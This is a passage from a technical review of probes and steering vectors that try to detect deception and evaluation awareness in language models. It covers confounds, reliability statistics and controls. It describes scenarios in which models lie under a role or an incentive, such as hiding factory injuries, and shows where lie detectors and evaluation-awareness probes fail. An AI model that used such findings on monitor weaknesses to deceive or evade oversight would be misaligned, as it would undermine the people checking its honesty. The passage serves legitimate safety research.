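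One example suggests how the reversal happens. A system prompt made the model a Boeing spokesperson and told it to protect the company's reputation. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX, and the model answered truthfully. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies didn't. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the default probe flags true answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

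Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a similar pattern in existing probes for truth and deception. In one of their tests, the model is told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so only the wrong answer follows the instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the existing probes ranked the wrong answers as more truthful. The probe made with Goldowsky-Dill's honest and dishonest instructions had an AUROC of 0.170.

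Natarajan and colleagues conclude from the variance result that the instructions matter so much because the probes detect the intent to deceive, not the content of what the model says. The recipe does rule out content, but the instruction could also affect the role the model is playing or whether its reply complies with the prompt.

### Why the facts mattered little and the stories mattered a lot

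The choice of facts mattered little because the same facts appear on both sides of the contrast. They would cancel in a difference of means. Logistic regression doesn't subtract the pairs, but it can't use the facts to predict the instruction if each fact appears equally often with both instructions. The facts can matter only if the instruction's effect varies from fact to fact.

In a story corpus, the text itself has to convey the trait. A story about a nervous character and one about a calm character share a topic at most, and the vector measures the differences between them. This is why van der Ben and colleagues could improve the arousal result for Apertus by using stories by a different author. With both methods, the vector depends on whatever differs between the two sides, and changing something they share has little effect.

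More varied training data doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) made probes for many open models with Goldowsky-Dill's recipe, then tried the more varied training sets from Natarajan and colleagues. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies) fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

### Thirty-six ways to describe a test

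The wording of a contrast matters even more when someone uses the vector to compare models. Several groups have built vectors for evaluation awareness by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that describe ordinary use. They measured how well the vector separates new examples in each model and whether this score rises with model size. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested whether the result depends on how the prompts announce the test.

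Noël wrote six descriptions of an evaluation, such as a trial monitored by human supervisors, and six of ordinary use, such as a private chat. Pairing each evaluation description with each ordinary-use description gives 36 contrasts. The two descriptions in a contrast surround the same tasks, so a difference between the mean activations can only come from the descriptions. Noël took the activations from ten small open models in four families.

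The vector depended much more on the wording of the descriptions than on the tasks. Two vectors made with the same pair of descriptions but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two made with different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37 (an angle of 68 degrees). A vector made with a single task had a cosine of 0.99 with the vector made with all of them. Of the variation in the vectors, 27% was common to all the descriptions, 40% was specific to the description of the evaluation, and 32% was specific to the description of ordinary use, the "neutral" side. The wording of the neutral side therefore matters almost as much as the wording of the side that shows the trait.

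With activations from the last token alone, the cosines were 0.98 for the same wording and 0.35 for different wordings, so the long descriptions were not simply outweighing the tasks in the average over tokens. The effect also extends beyond evaluation awareness. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares truth probes made from bare statements (for example, that Paris is in France) with probes made after asking the model whether the statement is correct, and finds that the added question changes the probe's direction.

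As with the detectors of invented entities, a low cosine between two vectors doesn't by itself show that they give different readings, so Noël scored each vector on 400 new prompts, a mix of questions from a situational awareness test and real user requests. The score was the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3. The table shows three of the 36 contrasts in four Qwen2.5 models. All three use the same description of a monitored trial and differ only in how they describe ordinary use.

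| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

With the first description, larger models seem more aware of being evaluated, and with the last they seem less aware. Across all 36 contrasts, the correlation with model size was positive for 21 and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Two published studies reported trends in opposite directions, and both their correlations fall within this range, so their disagreement could come from their prompts, although they also studied different models.

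A correlation over four models is usually too noisy to interpret. To check for noise from the choice of prompts, Noël split the 400 prompts into halves and computed each contrast's trend separately on each half. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78, which implies a reliability of 0.87 for the full set. So each wording produces its own trend in these four models, and that trend isn't due to the particular prompts used, though it could still be due to the choice of models.

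### How many wordings does a comparison need?

More test prompts can't fix a comparison in which each wording favors different models. Noël expresses this with a formula from generalizability theory, a branch of psychological testing that separates the sources of variation in a score. If we average over k wordings and n blocks of test items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

R = V_m / (V_m + V_mw/k + V_mi/n + V_res/(kn))

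The terms are variances:

- V_m is the variance between models that remains after averaging over all possible wordings and items.
- V_mw measures how far a wording raises some models' scores relative to others'.
- V_mi measures the same for a block of items.
- V_res is everything left over.

The formula has no term for a wording's tendency to raise every model's score equally, because that leaves the differences between models unchanged. R ranges from 0 to 1 and is roughly the squared correlation between the measured scores and the scores we would get with unlimited wordings and items.

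To see how it works, take invented variances of V_m = 1, V_mw = 4, V_mi = 0.3 and V_res = 4. With one wording and one block of items,

R = 1 / (1 + 4 + 0.3 + 4) = 0.11

With 100 blocks, the last two terms almost vanish but the 4 for the wording stays:

R = 1 / (1 + 4 + 0.003 + 0.04) = 0.20

With nine wordings and only one block,

R = 1 / (1 + 0.44 + 0.3 + 0.44) = 0.46

Eight extra wordings thus help much more than 99 extra blocks of items. Reaching a reliability of 0.80, a common standard, would take 17 wordings with 100 blocks. With a single block, even unlimited wordings would give only R = 1/1.3 = 0.77.

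Noël's estimates for the four Qwen2.5 models are worse. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score, and R was 0.018 with one wording and one set of items. R would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited items, but to 0.54 with unlimited wordings, so no number of wordings would bring it to 0.80 with the same items. Noël arrives at a requirement of about nine wordings only by assuming that models really differ as much as the published scores suggest.

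Vectors can detect a trait well even when R is low. If every wording gave every model an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.96, each vector would be a good detector, but the models would differ too little for us to rank them. We therefore use R to judge whether we can compare models and AUROC to judge how well a vector works in one of them. The AUROCs in the table above are equivalent to 0.63 to 0.75, so these vectors were also weak detectors.

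### How much of the score comes from something else?

Even the part of a score that doesn't depend on the wording may have little to do with evaluation awareness, because the two kinds of prompt in the 400-prompt test set are easy to tell apart by their vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993 on prompts it hadn't seen. Multiple-choice test questions contain words like "choice" and "would", while real requests contain words like "write" and "message". A vector that responded to those words would score well, though these results don't prove that the vectors do so.

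Noël then measured how well a vector with no relevant content scores. Manek (2026), one of the two earlier studies, had released its vectors for the Qwen2.5 models and the 204 contrast pairs behind them. Noël recomputed the difference of means after randomly swapping the two sides of about half the pairs. This keeps the model, the texts and the method but removes the consistent contrast between testing and ordinary use. Across four models and two possible prompt formats, the scrambled vectors averaged 70 to 116% of the published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while the scrambled vectors averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other.

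Scrambled vectors can score this high for two reasons. The two kinds of test prompt differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them slightly, with an average AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer in Noël's measurements. The score then uses the best of 24 to 36 layers and ignores the sign, which makes the reported separation larger than it is at a typical layer. A score of 0.2 may therefore be no better than an arbitrary vector's, even though it would look meaningful against a baseline of zero.

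Some published scores exceeded this baseline by at least two standard deviations, the margin Noël required. One model met it in the first format, and two others met it in the second. Which models seem aware of evaluations therefore depends on a formatting choice that the released code doesn't specify. The other earlier study, by Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), was more robust. Its correlation between score and model size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 after Noël subtracted the amount expected from choosing the best layer, but Noël couldn't repeat the scrambling test on its 15 models.

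The score also depended on details of the software. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure, all consistent with the published description, that differed in details such as which layers to include and how to encode line breaks. The choice of version explained 27.5% of the variance in the score, more than any other factor in that analysis. Published descriptions can also be ambiguous about the wording itself. Natarajan and colleagues, whose paper is devoted to wording, give the negative half of their default pair as "a deceptive person" in one place and "a dishonest person" in another.

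The main weakness of Noël's study is that the variance estimates come from four models in one family, none larger than 7 billion parameters. Noël repeated the design on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Correlations with model size again ranged from clearly negative to almost +1, but 67% were positive for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2. The model accounted for 3% of the variance for Qwen3 and 13% for OLMo-2, compared with under 1% for Qwen2.5. The wording mattered in every family tested, but the size of its effect varied. One person also chose the 36 contrasts, and a narrower set would have produced less variation.

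### Does instructed deception resemble the spontaneous kind?

Most deception probes are trained on models prompted to deceive, but a deployed model that deceives its users usually has no such instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In both settings, a system prompt describes a situation and a true fact, and the user asks about that fact. The instructed version adds a request to answer honestly, to fabricate, or to omit relevant information. The spontaneous version adds only an incentive to deceive. In one case, the model compiles a factory's safety records, and reporting an injury would lead to heavy fines. A judge model labeled which spontaneous replies were deceptive, while the instructed replies were labeled according to the instruction given.

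The table shows how well probes trained in one setting worked in the other.

| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception lost almost no performance when tested on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception had a moderate loss when tested on spontaneous deception, but the 0.893 is the best result from several token positions, obtained by training on the last token of the prompt and testing on the reply. Performance in this direction also depended heavily on the layer, with an accuracy of 0.50 at layers 20 and 25 and 0.87 at layer 35 in one run. Probes trained and tested on spontaneous deception varied by less than 0.02 over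 the same layers. The layer may therefore matter more when a probe has to work in a new setting than the small share of variance Natarajan and colleagues found for it suggests.

Probes trained on instructed replies failed when they also had to identify the type of deception. On spontaneous replies, they correctly labeled 99.5% of the honest ones but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous replies correctly labeled at least 92% of each type in the instructed setting. One plausible reason is that the probes trained on instructed replies detected traces of the instruction to fabricate or omit, which spontaneous replies don't contain. Luikham suggests two other explanations. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler signs, so a probe that can detect them also detects the obvious ones, or the noisier labels on spontaneous replies may have kept the probe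 from relying on details of one setting.

Measured over the reply, the spontaneous and instructed directions were moderately similar, with a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. This supports the idea that they share a component, but it can't explain why transfer worked better one way than the other, because cosine similarity is symmetric. At the last token of the prompt, the directions were nearly unrelated, with cosines of 0.05 and 0.01.

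Luikham studied one model, and another model wrote the scenarios, so the high scores may not hold for lies that arise in real use. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports worse results for preference-trained models. Its detectors separated prompted lies from truthful replies almost perfectly but were close to chance on most spontaneous lies, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.72 within the same scenario. Those spontaneous lies were subtle, which may explain some of the difference from Luikham's results.

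### The model's own replies or supplied text?

The evidence suggests that what differs between the two sides of the contrast matters more than whether the model writes its own replies. The reason to have the model write them is that a probe trained on supplied text may learn how the model processes other people's lies.

Von Klinski and colleagues compared probes trained on very different data, testing them on 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, a truthful answer follows an ordinary assistant prompt and a false answer follows the persona's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt alone. In the second, both answers follow the persona's prompt. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

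| What differs between the two sides in training | Replies in training | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest or "untruthful" | Supplied | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Instruction to be honest or "dishonest" | Supplied | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Instruction and reply, read after asking "Did you lie?" | Model's own | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Final reply only, after the same prompt | Paired replies | 0.906 | 0.901 |
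| Truth of a simple statement | Supplied | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Truth of a statement, including cases where the prompt demands a false answer | Supplied | 0.980 | 0.976 |

All three probes that learned from contrasting instructions got worse when the prompts no longer differed, and the one trained on the model's own replies declined most. The probes that learned from differences in the replies were almost unaffected. The best probe, designed by von Klinski and colleagues, used only supplied text. Its training data included yes-or-no questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. The true answer to these questions was both disobedient and unlikely, so the probe couldn't identify true answers by detecting obedience.

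The probes in the first two rows differ in more than a single word. One uses the principal component of the pair differences and the other uses logistic regression, and von Klinski and colleagues chose their layers differently. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap between 0.824 and 0.438 comes from the word. The second test is also biased because the model didn't write the truthful answers under the persona's prompt, so a probe might react to a reply that is out of character.

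Cooney and colleagues compared the probe based on supplied facts with the "Did you lie?" probe on models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The probe based on supplied facts had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, almost exactly chance, and the "Did you lie?" probe had 0.65. But both had an AUROC of 0.75, so they ranked lies above honest replies equally well. Using the model's own replies, or adding the follow-up question, made the threshold chosen on ordinary conversations work better.

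A probe has to read supplied text when the monitored model doesn't expose its activations. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes probes on an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, that read transcripts of agents running on Google's Gemini. The probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 57% of the deceptive transcripts at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 19% at a threshold that flagged 1%. Such a probe can find deception that is visible in the transcript, but not a lie that only Gemini's activations would reveal, because GLM processes the text without access to what led Gemini to produce it.

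## How can one tell whether a vector reads the trait or something else in the data?

A vector picks up every consistent difference between the two sides of its data, so a high AUROC on more examples of the same kind doesn't show which difference produces the scores. To find out, one has to separate the trait from whatever accompanies it in the data.

### How a confound gets into a vector

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents the trait and the second represents the text's format, with 0 for plain paragraphs and 3 for bulleted lists. If all the examples with the trait are bulleted and average (1,3), and all the examples without it are plain and average (0,0), the difference of means is (1,3). The table compares this vector's scores on two new texts with those of a vector for the trait alone.

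| New text | Activation | Score on (1,3) | Score on (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trait, bulleted | (0,3) | 2.85 | 0 |
| Trait, plain | (1,0) | 0.32 | 1 |

The confounded vector ranks the two texts in the wrong order. Its AUROC on held-out examples from the original source would still be close to 1, because the trait and the bullets also occur together in those examples.

Balancing the format fixes the vector. If half the texts on each side are bulleted, the averages are (1,1.5) and (0,1.5), and their difference is (1,0). But rough balance may not be enough. If the share of bulleted texts is higher by s on the trait side, the vector is (1,3s). Its dot product is 9s with the bulleted text and 1 with the plain one, so the plain text correctly scores higher only if s is below 1/9, or about 11 percentage points. The limit is this low because the format changes the activation three times as much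 as the trait does.

Adjusting for covariance can help with a partial confound. Suppose 80% of the trait texts and 20% of the others are bulleted, and the trait coordinate has a variance of 0.25 within each group. The difference of means is (1, 1.8), which still gives the wrong order. Fisher's discriminant is (4, 1.25), which gives dot products of 3.75 for the bulleted text and 4 for the plain one, so the order is now correct, but only barely. If every trait text is bulleted and no other text is, nothing in the data can separate the trait from the format.

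### Evaluation awareness or benchmark format?

Many probes for evaluation awareness are trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, so the context and the format change together. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the two on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four sets of prompts. A "standard" logistic regression probe was trained on the usual benchmark questions and user messages. A "balanced" probe was trained on all four sets, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24. Results at other layers were similar.

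| Prompts | Intended context | Format | Standard probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning test | Evaluation | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real user messages | Ordinary use | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

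The standard probe's classifications agreed with the format in all four rows. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user messages in the probe's training data. Formal language doesn't explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the user messages as evaluation when a language model rewrote them in an academic tone but left them free-form.

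The balanced probe's recovery is less convincing. Its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it could succeed by recognizing the sources. It classified every opening line of a dialogue as evaluation, though such lines contain little that would identify them as part of a test. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although researchers use these two collections of harmful requests to test models. The labels are also debatable, because a model could reasonably take a multiple-choice question for a test even if the question began as a real user's message.

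In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a better-controlled contrast of 16 prompt pairs matched in style, length and topic. The prompts in each pair shared a task and differed only in the wording about the situation, such as whether the model was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They computed a difference of means at the last token in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. On 100 prompts from MASK, the honesty benchmark, and 100 real chats, AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model.

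These pairs keep benchmark format from entering the vector the way it entered Devbunova's standard probe. But Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the test prompts still differ in topic, style and length. A vector that responds even slightly to one of those properties could separate the prompts. Scoring the same vector on user messages rewritten as benchmark questions would help show whether this is happening.

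In Nemotron, the 49-billion-parameter model, averaging the scores over all prompt tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers, so MASK prompts tended to score as less evaluation-like than ordinary chats. A threshold set with two other benchmarks was based on the opposite order. If the direction of the difference depends on the benchmark, the vector at those layers probably reads something other than evaluation in general.

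### Six controls

The following controls work for both purpose-built and pre-made vectors, though some need a different procedure.

| Control | Purpose-built vector | Pre-made vector | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Swap the sides of a random half of the pairs, rebuild the vector and score it | Shuffle the labels of the test examples and recompute AUROC | Shuffled results come close to the real one |
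| Random directions | Score many random vectors at the same layers | Do the same, or use random features from the same SAE | Many of them separate the examples equally well |
| Text-only classifier | Train it on the texts used to build the vector | Train it on half of the test texts | Words alone give the same ranking |
| Split data | Build a separate vector from each half | Choose the feature, layer and sign on one half and test on the other | The halves disagree |
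| New format | Rewrite the test examples in a format the training data lacked | Do the same, using the vector's documentation | Scores follow the format |
| Trait mentioned but absent | Add texts that discuss the trait without showing it | Do the same | These outrank texts that show the trait |

**Shuffled labels** show how high a score can get without any real signal. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained small neural networks to predict an object's usual color from a model's activations. The correct color was among a network's top ten guesses 82 to 88% of the time. Networks trained on shuffled labels scored 88 to 99%, because ten guesses cover most of the common colors. Without this control, Nadaf would have reported a false success for all six models.

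With a pre-made vector, shuffling the test labels shows the range of AUROCs to expect by chance. With 20 examples on each side, a useless vector's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.09. If the user picks the best of 32 layers and the layers are independent, the best AUROC will average about 0.69 even when the vector is useless. Real layers are correlated, so the inflation is smaller, but the user should still repeat the choice of layer after every shuffle so that the chance range includes it.

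Shuffling the labels can't reveal a confound that is present in both the training and the test data. For example, if the responses that show the trait also tend to contain bullets, shuffling breaks the labels' link to the bullets as well as to the trait, so a vector that reads bullets instead of the trait still passes easily.

**Random directions** have an average AUROC of 0.5 even on a badly confounded test, because reversing a direction turns 0.7 into 0.3 and both are equally likely. The AUROC of about 0.5 that Heidari and colleagues report for random directions therefore doesn't rule out a confound. It is more useful to check how often a random direction ends up as far from 0.5 as the vector does. Heidari and colleagues also found little spread between repeats, which is better evidence. However, their vector's 0.7 comes from its best layer, so the random directions should have been allowed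 their best layer too. Vectors built from scrambled pairs are a stricter baseline, since they did about as well as some published vectors in Noël's tests.

**A text-only classifier** shows whether a test can be passed without the model. Noël's word counter separated test questions from real requests almost perfectly, so a high score on those prompts was weak evidence of awareness. The user can then compare the vector with the classifier on the examples the classifier gets wrong. Suppose each labels 90 of 100 texts correctly. If the vector also fails on the classifier's ten mistakes, there is no evidence that it adds anything to word counts. If it gets eight of those ten right, it is probably using something else. Ten texts are too few to be sure, so it helps to write more examples in which the usual words are misleading.

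**Rebuilding the vector from separate halves of the data** measures its stability. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors from 5 to 30 pairs varied widely, while those from 200 to 500 pairs had cosines above 0.99 with each other. The halves should share no examples, because shared examples raise the cosine. The cosine between the two halves' vectors is about the square of each one's cosine with the true difference of means, which is the vector one would get from unlimited data of the same kind. If the two vectors have a cosine of 0.81 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.9 with the true difference of means.

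A stable vector can still be wrong, since any half of the confounded data above gives the same vector, (1,3). The confound can also be what makes the vector stable. In Braun's thesis, most vectors built from multiple-choice answers needed about 150 pairs to reach a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the vector built from 500 pairs. With an instruction before each question and no answer filled in, 10 pairs were enough for most behaviors, but the resulting vectors didn't steer any better. The instruction is the same in every pair, so its effect is consistent whether or not that effect is the trait.

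Rewriting the data in **new formats** tests whether the scores still follow the trait when its usual setting changes, but the rewriting can introduce its own confound. Some of Devbunova's rewritten questions accidentally included answers, and the standard probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After she removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%. The flawed rewrites would have made the effect of the format look smaller than it was.

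Comparing vectors from different formats cannot replace scoring examples. Nadaf built vectors that make a model perform simple tasks, such as giving an antonym. Each task had eight prompt templates, and Nadaf tested each template's vector on the other templates. After accounting for the task, the cosine between two templates' vectors explained at most an additional 1.1% of the variation in how well a vector transferred. This experiment tested steering rather than reading, but its result agrees with the earlier cases in which vectors at wide angles to each other gave similar readings.

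**Texts that mention a trait without showing it** can reveal whether a vector reads the topic instead of the trait. For sycophancy, these could be candid replies that explain what flattery is or quote a flatterer. The most informative comparison is with flattering replies that never use words like "flattery" or "praise". A vector for the trait should rank the flattering replies higher, while a vector for the topic will rank them lower. Some of Anthropic's false alarms for deception came from texts that mentioned deception but weren't deceptive.

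### Does successful steering prove what a vector means?

Researchers often steer with a vector to support their interpretation of it. If adding the vector makes a model more polite, for example, they conclude that the vector represents politeness. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, because many different vectors can have the same effect.

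Let o(h) be the scores that the model gives to all possible next tokens when the activation at some layer is h. For a small steering strength α,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how much each output score responds to each coordinate of h. Suppose J turns some vector v₀ into zero. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ steer the model identically. The same is true of any multiple of v₀, which gives infinitely many vectors with the same effect.

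They state three assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly enough for the linear approximation to hold.
- The prompts are varied enough that different levels of the trait produce different activations.
- J is not zero, so steering can have some effect.

The proof also requires a v₀ to exist, which these assumptions don't guarantee. A model has many more possible tokens than coordinates, so every direction could affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath point to measurements in which activations from 200 prompts varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 of the 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B. They acknowledge that they haven't verified whether the directions along which activations vary are connected to the ones that affect the output. If they took one activation per prompt, the activations couldn't have varied along more than 199 directions in any model. J also changes with the prompt,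 so the two vectors are fully equivalent only if v₀ has no effect on the output for any prompt.

Even so, two vectors that steer identically can give different readings. In the example with bulleted lists, suppose the later layers use only the trait coordinate, so J = (1 0). Then J maps both (1,0) and (1,3) to 1, and steering with either vector has the same effect. But when used to read the trait, they rank the bulleted text and the plain text in opposite orders. No steering experiment at this layer could therefore reveal that (1,3) is confounded.

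### How strong is the experimental evidence?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim with five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They changed each trait vector by adding a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it, then compared texts steered with the original and changed vectors. Trait scores differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 threshold they had set for a negligible difference. How much this shows depends on the trait vector's length. If its length were 10, adding a vector of length 1 would turn it by less than 6 degrees.

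In another test, they matched the vectors' lengths and measured the change in the model's output scores directly. Adding the vector changed the scores by 54 to 105% as much as steering had, so the output clearly responded to it. They emphasize that replacing the trait vector with a random one changed the scores more. Adding a vector of length L at right angles to the trait vector moves the activation by L, while replacing the trait vector with one of the same length at right angles to it moves the activation by √2 × L. If the output responded equally to every direction, the change from adding would therefore be about 0.71 times the change from replacing. The measured ratio for Qwen was 0.67 to 0.73, close to that prediction. Llama's ratio of 0.47 to 0.68 is somewhat better evidence for their view.

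They also compared each difference of means with a principal component from the same prompts. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but gave similar sentiment scores. They may have the same effect despite pointing in partly opposite directions, or neither may have had much effect at that strength.

Even if the proof leaves gaps, other experiments better support the practical conclusion that successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction. Braun's vectors from different types of prompt steered about equally well, despite cosine similarities between them as low as 0.07. Nadaf cites work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induced the same behavior.

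### When steering and decoding disagree

Nadaf compared steering with decoding in 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models. For decoding, he used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an intermediate activation to see which tokens that activation makes most likely. A combination counted as decodable if the correct answer was among the top ten tokens more than 10% of the time at some layer, and as steerable if adding the task's vector produced more than 10% correct answers.

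| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | 58 | 3 |
| Not decodable | 10 | 1 |

Steering and the logit lens disagreed most clearly on capital cities in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering gave the right capital 88% of the time, but the logit lens found it in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. A small neural network could recover the answer for five of the ten combinations where steering worked but the logit lens failed. No decoder that Nadaf tried could recover it for the other five.

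This is evidence that a vector can start a computation without representing its result. It doesn't show that the vectors work badly for reading, because Nadaf tried to decode the answer rather than scoring texts by projecting them onto the vector. The vectors were also for tasks, and traits may behave differently.

In a comparison closer to monitoring, Heidari and colleagues had a judge model rate how clearly each of six models stated that it was being tested, from 0 to 3. Across prompts, the correlation between these ratings and the vector's readings stayed below 0.19 in magnitude, and for four models it was no higher than with random directions. Yet steering toward the evaluation side of the same vector raised the peak average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the models where the effect was consistent.

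The correlation is low partly because the models rarely mentioned a test. The judge gave at least 93.9% of each model's replies a rating of 0. If 6% of replies have a positive rating, even a vector that ranked all of them first would have a rank correlation of only about 0.41. In Nemotron, where 0.17% of replies had a positive rating, the limit is 0.07. AUROC would have been a fairer measure. The ratings also depended on the judge's instructions. With looser instructions, the judge gave positive ratings to 57 to 67% of replies from the fine-tuned Olmo models, compared with 3 to 6% under the first instructions. Those were mostly replies that discussed the model's assigned role, so the looser ratings would be a poor standard for judging the vector.

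*The Steerable Self* reports that adding a difference of means was the most consistent way to shift all the Big Five personality traits in small Llama models, raising judged scores by about 25% at the best layer. Steering with probe directions, or removing a direction from the activations, had no reliable effect, even at the same layers. This fits the earlier evidence that differences of means usually steer better than probes.

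### What a causal test can rule out

Steering may still be a useful check, because it can rule out directions unrelated to the trait. In the example, a vector for format alone is (0,1). If J is (1 0), steering with this vector has no effect on the trait, although reading with it would separate the original examples perfectly. A researcher who saw only the AUROC might accept the vector, but a steering test would give a reason to question it.

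The reply is right about vectors that contain only a confound, but it doesn't help with (1,3), which also contains the trait. Checking for side effects can sometimes help. If later layers respond to the format, steering with (1,3) will produce bulleted lists along with the trait, and the researcher can see that something else has changed. If they don't, only new texts that combine trait and format differently will reveal the problem.

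A steering test can also mislead, whether it succeeds or fails. Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector improved the model's performance in mathematics mostly by making it start its responses with "To", so an apparent success can have a trivial cause. A vector may also fail the test but still accurately read a property that the model represents but doesn't use for the behavior being tested. Steering is therefore better as an additional test than as a requirement for a vector meant only for reading.

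### Which pairs predict an unreliable vector?

Some warning signs are visible in the training pairs before anyone uses the vector. Braun tested steering on 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B and found that it moved the model away from the target answer on about a third of test questions on average, with a range of 3 to 50% across behaviors. Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviors steering was unreliable for.

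The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between the vector v and the n pair differences dᵢ:

(1/n) Σᵢ cos(v, dᵢ)

Low agreement means that different pairs point in different directions, so their average describes few of them well. Dividing the length of v by the average length of the differences gives a quick estimate of agreement. This ratio was about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviors and below 0.25 for the least steerable. Such comparisons require the same number of pairs, because each difference contributes to v. Even n unrelated differences have an average cosine of about 1/√n with v, which is 0.32 for 10 pairs and 0.06 for 250.

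The second is the discriminability index, the gap between the two groups' average projections in units of their typical standard deviation:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the averages and s₊ and s₋ the standard deviations. This one bears directly on reading. If both groups are bell-shaped with equal spread, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.76. A vector with a low d′ can't even read its own training data well.

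Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six newer models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They added a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the trait group + total variance of the other group)

They also tried two more elaborate measures. Manifold capacity reflects how few dimensions are enough to keep the groups separable, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the pair differences occupy. The table shows each measure's correlation with how strongly the vector steered.

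| Measure | Range over six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47–0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The two simple measures did best. Both take the spread of the data into account, which may explain why Bas and Novak found no relationship between plain distance and steering. All these results come from multiple-choice questions, and none measures how well the vectors read new text.

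To find out why the measures work, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known trait direction and random noise from other features. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction. But the noise was independent of the label, so the simulation contained no confounds. With a confound, the ratio can be misleading. If noise with a variance of 0.25 is added to each coordinate in the bulleted-list example, the ratio is 55 times as high for the fully confounded data, which produce the wrong vector, as for the balanced data. The confounded data have a squared vector length of 10 and a total variance of 1, so the ratio is 10. In the balanced data, the squared length is 1 and the variation in format raises the total variance to 5.5, so the ratio is 0.18.
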